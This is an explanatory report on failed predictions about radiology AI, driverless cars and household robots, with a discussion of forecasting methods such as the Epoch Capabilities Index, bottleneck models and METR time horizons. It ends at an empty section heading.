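# Missed predictions of self-driving cars, household robots and AI radiologists, and what they imply for forecasts from general AI progress

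## What was predicted, and what had happened by the date given

Between about 2015 and 2017, several prominent AI researchers and company heads predicted when machines would drive cars without people or read medical scans better than doctors. Forecasts of robots that do housework are older, and new ones keep appearing. The driving and radiology forecasts grew out of deep learning, a method of training many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples. In the early 2010s, it made computers much better at recognising what is in a picture. Driving, diagnosing from a scan and clearing a table all seem to start with that ability, so the remaining work looked small.

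The predicted dates have passed, but radiologists still read scans, most cars still have drivers, and households still fold their own laundry. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel within a defined service area, did later reach paying customers in some American cities. People now bring up these misses whenever somebody argues from general AI progress that a particular kind of work will be automated. How much the misses prove depends first on what the forecasters said.

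A forecast such as "AI will replace radiologists" can mean at least three things. It can mean that a machine does some piece of work as well as a person, at least in tests, which is a claim about the task. It can also be a claim about use, that hospitals, taxi firms or households routinely use many such machines, or a claim about the job, that employers no longer pay people to do the work. A program can beat doctors on a set of test images without being used in any hospital, and hospitals can buy the program and still hire doctors. Test scores are evidence about the task, counts of rides or scans about use, and payrolls about the job. Most of the forecasters, and the people who later quoted them, moved between these claims without saying so.

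### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the most famous of these forecasts in 2016. According to Data Skeptic's *Are radiologists being replaced by AI?*, he was speaking at a conference on machine learning and the "market for intelligence". The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room and links to the video, recalls that Hinton was extraordinarily confident and that neither of the two AI researchers on stage with him, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, objected.

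Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. He then added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," a hedge that The New Republic includes and Gans omits. He also compared the radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff and has not yet looked down. Hinton repeated the remark, including the hedge, in a magazine interview that a reader copied onto the forum of the radiology site AuntMinnie. He mentioned in the interview that he had said the same thing at a hospital, where it "did not go down too well".

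Counting from 2016, Hinton's five-year period ended in 2021, and his ten-year period ends by the close of 2026. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the longer period as "10 at most", which is firmer than what Hinton said, because his "might" allows for a later date. But Hinton named no later date at the time, so it is fair to hold him to the two he gave.

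Taken literally, Hinton's forecast was only that deep learning would do better than radiologists at the task of reading scans. He gave no year in which hospitals would switch over or stop hiring. But his advice to stop training people only makes sense if the job goes too. The New Republic's writer, a radiology resident, lists ten or eleven years of training: four years of medical school, a preliminary year, four years of residency and one or two of further specialisation. A student who entered medical school in 2016 would therefore finish in 2026 or 2027, just as the longer of Hinton's dates ran out. If reading scans were the whole job, the advice would have followed from the forecast.

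Radiologists are physicians who specialise in medical imaging, which includes X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI, but reading scans is only part of their job. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, says diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest goes on overseeing examinations, explaining results to the treating doctors and sometimes to patients, teaching, and checking whether the right scan was ordered. Some radiologists also carry out image-guided procedures. Hinton has since explained, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), that his model of a radiologist was one former student who did nothing but interpret scans and "didn't particularly like people". Gans therefore separates Hinton's forecast, which was within his expertise, from his advice, which depended on much that was outside it.

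The prediction about jobs was wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade. The record on reading scans is more mixed. Most radiology programs look for one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest CT scan. Mousa, quoted by Gans, says a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. The programs did well where developers had put in the effort and had clean data. So Hinton may have been roughly right about some narrow questions, but he was wrong about reading scans in general in 2021 and, as far as the evidence goes, in 2026.

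Hinton has since described his forecast in different ways. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in 2025 he told the New York Times he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about timing, not direction. In the June 2026 Big Technology interview, he called it a bad prediction and said he had been "way early", but he also recalled having said that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. That is a claim about use, and it is harder to satisfy than the one he made on stage. Journalists have stated the forecast even more strongly. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary, Hinton declared that AI would soon kill the profession.

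### Driving

SAE, the engineers' society that sets standards for the car industry, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, which is driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but a person in the driver's seat has to watch the road throughout and correct any mistake. At level 4, the car does all of the driving within set limits, such as one city or certain weather, and has to bring itself to safety when something goes wrong, so nobody inside needs to watch the road. At level 5, the car does the same without those limits.

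The numbering makes levels 2 and 4 seem close, which has caused a lot of confusion. At level 2 a person must be ready to correct every error, so a car can drive for hours without fault and still be nowhere near fit to drive empty. At level 3 the person may look away but must take over when the car signals. Ford decided in 2016 to skip level 3, and its chief technical officer, Raj Nair, gave the handover between car and driver as the reason, according to Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016).

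Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted in 2015 that the first fully autonomous Tesla would appear in 2018 and that regulators would approve it by 2021. This is Hiltzik's paraphrase in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, which reports on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's yearly scorecard of forecasts. Both parts of the prediction failed. Unusually, Musk gave separate dates for the technology and its approval, three years apart. Wide use requires approval, which can be slow even when the technology works.

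Ford's promise is the easiest to check because the company was specific about almost every detail. On 16 August 2016 it said that it intended to put a "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle" into service in 2021, carrying passengers for a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service. Government Technology's *Ford* describes level 4 as the ability to handle all aspects of driving without a human. Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, adds that sales to consumers would come later. The car would have no steering wheel or pedals.

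Ford was predicting large-scale use. It expected its entire test fleet to reach about 30 cars by the end of that year and planned to triple it in the next. To reach high volume, it invested $75 million in Velodyne, a maker of lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light), bought a computer-vision company and put money into detailed maps. Electrek judged the 2021 target to be in line with most of the car industry and behind Google and Tesla. According to Hiltzik, carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms were all predicting, through 2017, that self-driving cars would be available by 2022 at the latest. Ford had no such car in commercial operation in 2021.

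On 18 September 2016, a month after Ford's announcement, John Zimmer, co-founder and president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, published an essay on the future of city transport. Krisher (2016) reported on it the same day in *Exec*. In *Lyft Co-Founder*, Zimmer expected "a fully autonomous fleet of cars" to handle most of the company's rides nationwide within five years. He also predicted that "private car ownership will all-but end in major U.S. cities" by 2025. The second forecast depended on the first, because Zimmer expected most city-dwellers to give up their cars once driverless rides became cheaper than owning one, which he said cost the average American $9,000 a year.

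CleanTechnica's *Lyft CEO* (2016) interpreted Zimmer's forecast to mean that self-driving cars would handle all Lyft rides within ten years, or by 2026. In a set of Lyft slides, Castor repeated both of Zimmer's forecasts and added a forecast of one billion electric autonomous rides a year by 2025, or about 2.7 million a day. These are all forecasts about use, but they are close to forecasts about drivers' jobs. If most rides had no driver, most of the driving work on Lyft's network would disappear, unless the network grew fast enough to make up for it.

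None of these predictions came true by the date given. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) still describes a driverless taxi to readers as Uber or Lyft without the human driver.

Brooks also points out that "self-driving car" originally meant a car that a family might own, with no driver on board or steering remotely, but now means a taxi service. In his account, General Motors' Cruise was the first to run such a service regularly in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco. GM suspended it in late 2023 and disbanded it in December 2024. Google's sister company Waymo has been the clear leader since then, with Amazon's Zoox a distant second. Brooks does not consider Tesla's service operational in the way the other two are.

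Ford was therefore right that level 4 cars would operate in fleets for hire, but it had the date wrong, and other companies deployed them. Musk's forecast has proved less accurate, since no Tesla can yet drive anywhere by itself. Some of the scoring also depends on how much remote human help is allowed. Brooks still held in January 2024 that no self-driving cars were deployed, although Cruise and Waymo had both sent cars through San Francisco with nobody at the wheel.

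### The home

*A Robot in Every Home* (Gates, January 2007) sets no deadline, though it is often treated as the classic failed forecast about household robots, largely because of its title. In the first paragraph, Bill Gates concedes that nobody can say "when—or even if" the robotics industry will reach critical mass. He did expect robotic devices to become a nearly ubiquitous part of daily life, as the personal computer had, but he pictured most of them as specialised machines for single chores, which people might not even call robots. A year later, in Scientific American's *CES Special* (2008), he described cleaning an apartment as "really a tough problem" and stressed that he had never promised an overnight change.

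The dated forecasts in Gates's article came from others. South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication hoped to put a robot in every home in the country by 2013, a goal that can fairly be counted as a miss. The Japanese Robot Association forecast that the personal-robot industry would be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025, ten times its size when Gates wrote. Gates himself predicted where robotics was heading but gave no year by which his forecast could be judged wrong.

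Gates also explained why homes are difficult for robots. Car manufacturing already had about one robot for every ten workers, while the domestic robots he could point to were vacuum cleaners and toys. In a factory, engineers arrange the surroundings to suit the machine, so the same part arrives in the same position thousands of times and a fence keeps people away. In a kitchen, which isn't arranged this way, a robot has to work out where it is among the objects in the room and grasp things of different size, texture and fragility. Gates noted that it could fail even to tell an open door from a window. It also has to react in time. A program that reads every sensor, then computes a response, then moves the motors may still be processing old readings when the robot's wheels reach the top of the stairs.

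Cheaper computing has eased some of this since 2007, but the variety of homes is still a problem. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* points out that every household holds different things in different places, and that people keep moving them. Touch is also difficult. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, sees the hard part as handling glassware without crushing it.

Manufacturers have recently been making promises with dates again. In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would build 10,000 of its Optimus humanoid robots that year. A year later he spoke of several hundred, and he now expects the first commercial shipments in 2027, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*. Optimus is only partly a household robot, since Tesla presents it as a machine for unsafe and repetitive work, but the prediction was far off even though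 it covered only one year.

The American company 1X has intended NEO, its soft-bodied humanoid robot, for the home from the start. On 30 April 2026, 1X (2026) said it planned to ship the first robots to customers that year and to reach a capacity of more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. It also reported that it had sold out its first year's production of over 10,000 units within five days of the launch in October 2025. In April 2026, the robots it produced were going to its own laboratory and internal home tests.

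Sales figures of this kind are weak evidence of use. UBTECH, a Chinese manufacturer, took more than 13,000 orders for its humanoid companion, the U1, each with a small refundable deposit. GeekWeek's *Przełomowy humanoid miał podbić świat. Ruszyły dostawy i jest zaskoczenie* cites an estimate of 1,500 to 2,000 deliveries in 2026. The first buyers were businesses, which use the robot mainly for presentations and for receiving and attracting customers.

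NEO's abilities are modest so far. SMARTmania reports that at one of the first press trials, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled all of these movements. The first owners' robots will do only basic chores alone, but owners can book a 1X employee to operate the robot for the others. Vargas wrote in July 2026 that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can take on everyday housework.

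### The predictions and their outcomes

| Who and when | What would happen | Deadline | Claim | At the deadline | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021; "might be" 2026 | Task, with the job implied | Missed in 2021 | Ten years running out; programs mostly answer single questions |
| Musk, 2015 | Fully autonomous Tesla, then approval | 2018; 2021 | Task, then permission for use | Missed both | No Tesla that drives itself everywhere |
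| Ford, August 2016 | Level 4 cars in high-volume ride-hailing | 2021 | Use | Missed | Other companies run robotaxis in some cities |
| Zimmer (Lyft), September 2016 | Most Lyft rides driverless | 2021 | Use, with the job close behind | Missed | Lyft still relies on human drivers |
| Zimmer (Lyft), September 2016 | Private car ownership all but over in major US cities | 2025 | Use | Missed | City-dwellers still own cars |
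| Gates, January 2007 | Robotic devices nearly everywhere in daily life | None | Use | No date to score | Robot vacuums; general helpers barely on the market |
| South Korean ministry, before 2007 | A robot in every home | 2013 | Use | Missed | Still far off |
| Musk, January 2025 | 10,000 Optimus robots built | End of 2025 | Production, a condition of use | Missed: several hundred | Commercial shipments expected in 2027 |
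| 1X, April 2026 | First NEO shipments to customers | End of 2026 | First step towards use | Still open | Basic chores alone, a remote operator for others |

Only Hinton's forecast and the first half of Musk's gave a date for an ability. Nearly all the others gave dates for production or use, which can be missed for reasons that have little to do with how good the AI is. Ford might have missed its 2021 date because the software could not drive well enough, nobody could show that it was safe, a permit was missing or the business lost money, and the miss alone does not show which. A company can also meet a delivery date without the ability that buyers have in mind. 1X, for example, will meet its date if it ships a robot by the end of the year, even if the robot still needs a person in a headset for most of the housework.

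## How a forecast runs from general AI progress to one field of work

Forecasters can get from general AI progress to a date for one kind of work in two ways. A general-factor forecast extrapolates a single overall measure of AI capability to the date when it reaches the level the work requires. A domain-bottleneck forecast uses the date when the slowest obstacle particular to the field, such as data, reliability, proof of safety or permits, is expected to be overcome. Writing each method as a short formula makes it easier to see which numbers have been measured and which are guesses.

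### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines each AI model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one overall score.

No single benchmark can do this for long. Early language models all score about zero on a hard mathematics test, and recent ones all score close to 100% on an easy test of common sense, so neither test shows how far one model is ahead of another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many tests of different difficulty into one long scale. They assume that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

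score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. Capability and difficulty share one scale, much as a chess website can rate both its players and its puzzles. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. More capable models approach 100% and less capable ones approach zero, and the curve flattens towards both ends.

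The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 points. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should get 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

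Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so Epoch AI estimates them from a table of benchmark scores. Most of the table is empty because testers run each model on only some of the benchmarks, but the scores are enough as long as the tests overlap. If testers run models A and B on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's scores make it possible to compare A with C. Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at zero and had a computer adjust the numbers to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each number. The current fit covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

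Neither version uses a model's release date or the computing power that went into training it. The best scores have still risen over time in nearly a straight line, which is a large part of why the index appeals to forecasters.

The point scale is arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, nor would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Fifteen points has no everyday meaning beyond being three quarters of the gap between those two models.

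### From a score to a date

Since September 2024 the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, Epoch AI finds, compared with 6 points a year for models without "reasoning", which means working through a problem at length before answering. Take 15 points a year as a round figure. Suppose that the best models have just reached 50% in one field and that another field is 30 points harder. Then

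delay = difference in difficulty / yearly rise = 30 / 15 = 2 years

and the models should reach 50% in the harder field two years later. At 6 points a year, they would need five. The forecast therefore depends on the pace holding as well as on the 30.

A car needs a score well above 50%, however. To find when a model will reach a higher score s, the forecaster adds ln(s / (1 − s)) / a points to the difficulty, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 15 points a year, the two slopes from Epoch AI's example give the following waits after a model reaches 50%.

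| Score required | Further wait, slope 0.21 | Further wait, slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 99% | 1.5 years | 3.8 years |
| 99.9% | 2.2 years | 5.8 years |

Each nine after that adds about nine months with the steep slope and almost two years with the shallow one. So even a forecaster who believes entirely in a single factor should expect a long gap between a good demonstration and a dependable product, at least in fields where scores rise slowly with capability.

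These waits are calculated from the formula, which is least reliable at the top of the curve. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, and lowers any score above 99.9% to 99.9% before fitting. The fit was not designed to distinguish one failure in a thousand from one in a million. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point with the example of an aircraft's autopilot, for which any performance below the last fraction of a per cent may be equally useless.

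### Why one number might be enough

The formula would be pointless if models that did well on one test did badly on the next. Mostly they don't. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models that took them, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. For pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, it was 0.79, and for pairs from different categories it was still 0.68. (Epoch AI's notes on the method count 15 benchmarks and attach the two category figures the other way round, but tests of the same kind ought to agree more, so this looks like a slip.)

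The single number also predicts individual scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found an average R² between predicted and actual scores of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. They also found that a straight line drawn through the leading scores in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year, because reasoning models arrived just then. That is a good result for a forecast of the index, but it isn't evidence about fields the index doesn't cover.

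Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same kind of data. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first sum accounted for about half the variation, and all its main weights were positive and of similar size, so it roughly measures how well a model does across all the benchmarks. The analysts had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which could itself strengthen the common pattern.

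The second component was much smaller, close to the size that random data could produce. Models that score high on it are good at long computer tasks and weak at vision and mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than expected on a coding test and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on the image test.

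### Release dates, model size and money

Scores on different AI benchmarks can be correlated because a model from 2025 is better than one from 2019 at almost anything. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks covering a wide span of release dates will tend to show higher correlations for this reason. Similarly, height and vocabulary are closely correlated among people aged two to twenty because both increase with age.

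In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tried to measure how much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from the models' age. He took 19 models with results on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. He then drew a straight line through each benchmark's scores against release date, kept only each model's distance above or below the line, and repeated the analysis. The first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation.

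So the objection about dates is correct, but accounting for dates removes only a modest part of the common factor. Adjusting with a straight line may leave some of the effect of age in place, since scores on these tests often rise slowly, then fast, then slowly again. The 77% also can't be compared with Epoch AI's one half, because a first component has much less variation to explain across five tests than across dozens.

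Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks then turned negative, and the ten averaged −0.24, which he reads as evidence of specialisation underneath the general factor. The average is weak evidence for that, because the five tests carry nearly equal weight in the factor. Once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must sum to roughly zero, so the average correlation would be about −0.25 for any set of models. The pattern of correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science still rose and fell together, as did school arithmetic and coding, which suggests at least two groups of skills.

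On four of the benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released since September 2024. If this continued, the case for a single factor would weaken while more people rely on it. But the later group contains only four models, and Krakauer acknowledges he cannot confirm the change statistically.

The factor may also lack what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it may not measure what people take it to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted several statistical models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor in the usual analysis was largely a stand-in for model size. In a version that separated size from capability, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. If the ECI has the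 same problem, part of its rise comes from developers building larger models, and that part carries over to a new field only if larger models help there too.

The reason the scores rise together matters most for forecasting. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they all improve because customers want all of them and developers work on each one.

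Some evidence supports each view. Language models trained on ordinary web text overtook programs that specialists had built for particular language tasks, as one would expect if the ability were deep. In favor of the contingent view, developers now spend heavily on training material for particular industries, and Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view and calls the evidence from Claude "not very strong".

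In a deep world, general progress should improve household robots and driverless cars even if nobody works on them specifically. In a contingent world, each field's progress depends on how quickly people pay for its data and training, so the overall index can rise for years while a neglected field barely improves. The general-factor forecast works only if the world is close to the deep one, or if investment reaches every field at a similar rate.

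### What the index leaves out

None of the 59 benchmarks in the Epoch AI list requires a machine to move anything in the physical world, and none tests driving or focuses on reading medical scans. The closest are PIQA, which uses written questions to test physical common sense, and VPCT, which uses pictures to test understanding of physics. The rest are mostly mathematics, coding, science questions, puzzles, games and office work on a computer.

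This leaves the 30 points in the worked example without a source. Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models that have taken it, and the models in the index have not taken a test in clearing tables or turning left across traffic, so the forecaster has to supply the number. A score from a robot benchmark would help, but not if nearly every system failed it. Ho and colleagues warn that their estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are very uncertain and probably too high, because most results sit on the flat bottom of the curve, where small and huge gaps between a model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty produce similar scores. They suggest that it may be better to forecast a single benchmark by extrapolating its own scores, without the index. In effect, they recommend forecasting a field separately whenever it may depend on skills of its own.

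Epoch AI points out that a highly specialised system can also get a low ECI score while being very capable in its domain. A car's driving software might be excellent and have no meaningful ECI score.

Even "30 points harder" is less well defined than it sounds. Equal gaps on the ECI represent equal differences in capability only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, stretched or shifted, as the index assumes. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that other curves can fit the data just as well and give different distances. This is a minor fault for ranking models, because their order would hardly change, but a forecast that divides points by points per year depends on the distances.

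One remedy is to give each model several capability numbers instead of one, and to let each benchmark draw on them in its own proportions. Most people solve ARC-AGI puzzles easily but do badly on graduate science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly on both tests. The usual version adds the capabilities, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. Another version multiplies them, so one weak capability holds down the whole score however strong the others are. Driving seems closer to the second version, because perfect knowledge of the traffic code doesn't help a car that fails to see a cyclist. But all these versions require estimating many more quantities from the same half-empty table.

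Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but they can't show whether a field is progressing faster or slower than AI in general. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the method scales each index to rise at the same overall rate as the general one. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks because the general collection contained almost none on that subject. An index for physical work would need all of its benchmarks added, because the general collection has none.

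### The slowest step

A domain-bottleneck forecast starts from the work and lists what has to happen before machines do it. At least five steps lie between a capable general model and a changed occupation.

1. Transfer of skill: the system has to do the work itself, with the sensors, objects and situations of that field, and not just a related task on a computer.
2. Reliability: it has to do the work nearly every time, including in the long tail, the very many situations that are each rare but together occur often.
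3. Proof of safety: the developer has to convince regulators, insurers or buyers that the remaining failures are rare enough, which can take years even when it is already true.
4. Rollout: somebody has to pay for the machines, build them, get permits and run them in large numbers.
5. Change in jobs: employers have to reorganise the work so that they no longer need a person for the parts the machine doesn't do.

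The first two steps settle a claim about the task, a claim about use needs the next two as well, and a claim about the job needs all five. If work on the steps can go on side by side, the date is

T = the latest of T1, T2, T3, T4 and T5

where each T is the date on which that step is complete. If every step has to wait for the one before, the durations add up instead. Real projects fall somewhere in between. A company can apply for permits while it is still improving its software, but it can't gather convincing safety records for software it is about to replace.

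An example with invented numbers shows how this formula differs from the general-factor formula. Suppose that, for a claim about use, transfer takes two years, reliability four, proof three and rollout five. The total wait is five years if all four run side by side and fourteen if they run in sequence. Now suppose that AI progress doubles in speed, and that this halves the time for transfer and reliability but doesn't change the time for proof or rollout. The wait is still five years if they run side by side, and it falls to eleven if they run in sequence. Under the general-factor formula, the same doubling would have cut the whole wait in half.

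A forecaster who trusts the general index may expect AI to improve the other steps too, but has to argue for that separately at each step. A sufficiently capable system might design cheaper robots, run better safety tests and help with the paperwork. The ECI doesn't measure how quickly a regulator decides or a factory gets built.

Domain-bottleneck forecasts can also go wrong, because an obstacle often blocks only one way of doing the job. Someone who listed everything a car needs to drive anywhere in any weather would have been too pessimistic about robotaxis, since the companies that run them chose particular cities and left the rest for later. A long list of obstacles can also make any date look too early, and it isn't obvious how a forecaster can tell when the list is complete.

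### What would tell the two models apart

In the general-factor model, a field where AI progress has lagged, such as housework, follows the same path as the fields ahead of it, some years later. In the domain-bottleneck model, it progresses at its own pace, which might be slow for a decade and then fast once somebody solves the problem that was slowing it.

Slowly rising scores in a field are consistent with the general-factor formula, because the field may have a shallow slope, as WeirdML does. But the formula does require the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(s / (1 − s)), to rise in a straight line as the ECI rises. If the ECI starts rising faster, the field's log odds should speed up at the same time and in the same proportion.

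Ho and colleagues find that the index sped up around April 2024, with the leading models improving almost twice as fast afterwards. A robot or driving benchmark with consistent results from before and after that date would therefore be a useful test. If the odds of success there also began to rise about twice as fast, that would favour the general factor. If they continued as before, or rose only when a company collected more data of the right kind, that would favour the bottleneck.

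This comparison still leaves some doubt, because investors have been putting money into every part of AI at once. Robots might improve faster after 2024 because investors were paying for robot data, as in the contingent world. A cleaner experiment would keep the robot and its training data the same and replace only its general model with a more capable one, so that any improvement had to come from general capability. Epoch AI suggests a related test for language models: find an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and check whether scores on it follow the general factor. But it admits that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what it saw in training.

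Forecasters also need to state the field's difficulty in advance, because otherwise no miss can count against the general-factor model. If robots can't clear the table by the forecast date, the forecaster can say that housework turned out to be 60 points harder instead of 30, move the date back two years and keep the formula. Domain-bottleneck forecasters can do the same by naming a new bottleneck. In both cases, the second forecast deserves less trust than the first unless evidence other than the miss supports the revision.

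### What the forecasters of 2016 extrapolated from

None of the predictions from 2015 to 2017 was a general-factor forecast in this sense. The ECI did not exist then, and its current version excludes models released before 2023. Such an index would also have had little to summarise, because the successful systems of the time each did one thing. AlphaGo, which became famous in 2016, was superhuman at Go, but as Epoch AI remarks, it made no sense to ask it to do anything else.

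Hinton had no general measure of AI that could have misled him. As far as his words show, he extended deep learning's success with pictures to medical images, a fairly small extension, and then to advice about an occupation, a much larger one. Of the five steps, he went from the first to the last and said little about the three in between.

The driving forecasts are harder to classify. Musk at least gave separate dates for the technology and its approval. Ford was spending on lidar and maps, so its forecast was much closer to a domain-bottleneck forecast than to an extrapolation from general AI progress, and it still missed. Ford seems to have identified several of the right obstacles but badly underestimated how long at least one of them would take. Zimmer's forecast extended to later steps, rollout and prices.

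The misses can't directly refute the general-factor formula, since nobody had used it. They do bear on the assumption, which many of its users share with Hinton, that once a machine has the central skill, the rest of the work will follow within a few years. Forecasters today have one advantage over those of 2016, because general models can already do many different tasks, and some of that ability might carry over to a robot or a car. Experiments with robots can test whether it does, which is a question about the first step.

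## Whether gains in general models carry over to physical work

To test whether robots and driverless cars get better as language models do, some researchers have compared how fast AI improves in different fields, and others have changed the general model that controls a robot and counted how often the robot succeeds.

### Growth rates in different fields

The broadest comparison comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI systems by their time horizon. This is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes.

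METR began with software and research tasks and turned to other fields in July 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* uses nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many AI systems and some evidence of how long the tasks take people. It assumes that

success = 1 / (1 + e^(β × (log₂ t − log₂ h)))

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the system's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A task as long as the horizon has a 50% chance. With β at 0.6, its average on METR's software tasks, every doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

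The method works only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. Video doesn't meet this condition. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and still got 67% right on videos of half an hour to an hour, so METR left video out of its main results.

Some of the inputs are rough. Where a benchmark reported only one overall percentage, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and solved for the horizon that matched that percentage. This shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method's result on METR's own software tasks. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on one set of mathematics problems, and for a set of coding problems he relied on how long similar ones had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews.

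In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best systems had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* describes how simple some of these tasks are. Those in OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks METR used, take people a median of about 112 seconds, and the best systems at the time completed little more than 40% of them. OSWorld's creators found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they sampled, often after the system had planned the right steps. Robots have even more trouble carrying out the steps they plan.

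Driving was the only physical field with a reported growth rate. Tesla's driver-assistance system improved at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR also gathered scores for RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks, but reported no rate for robots in its main findings.

Newer measurements cover mostly desk work. METR (2026) expanded its software tasks in January and again found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports faster progress since 2023, with a doubling every 131 days (95% confidence interval: 107 to 161 days). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the test has too few tasks that long. *Think Fast* (2026) found doubling times of 246 to 387 days, depending on the category, for models that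 had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The differences between categories are uncertain, since several contain only a few benchmarks.

A doubling also represents different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 software tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If doublings aren't comparable within software, they are even less comparable between software and driving.

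### Where the driving rate comes from

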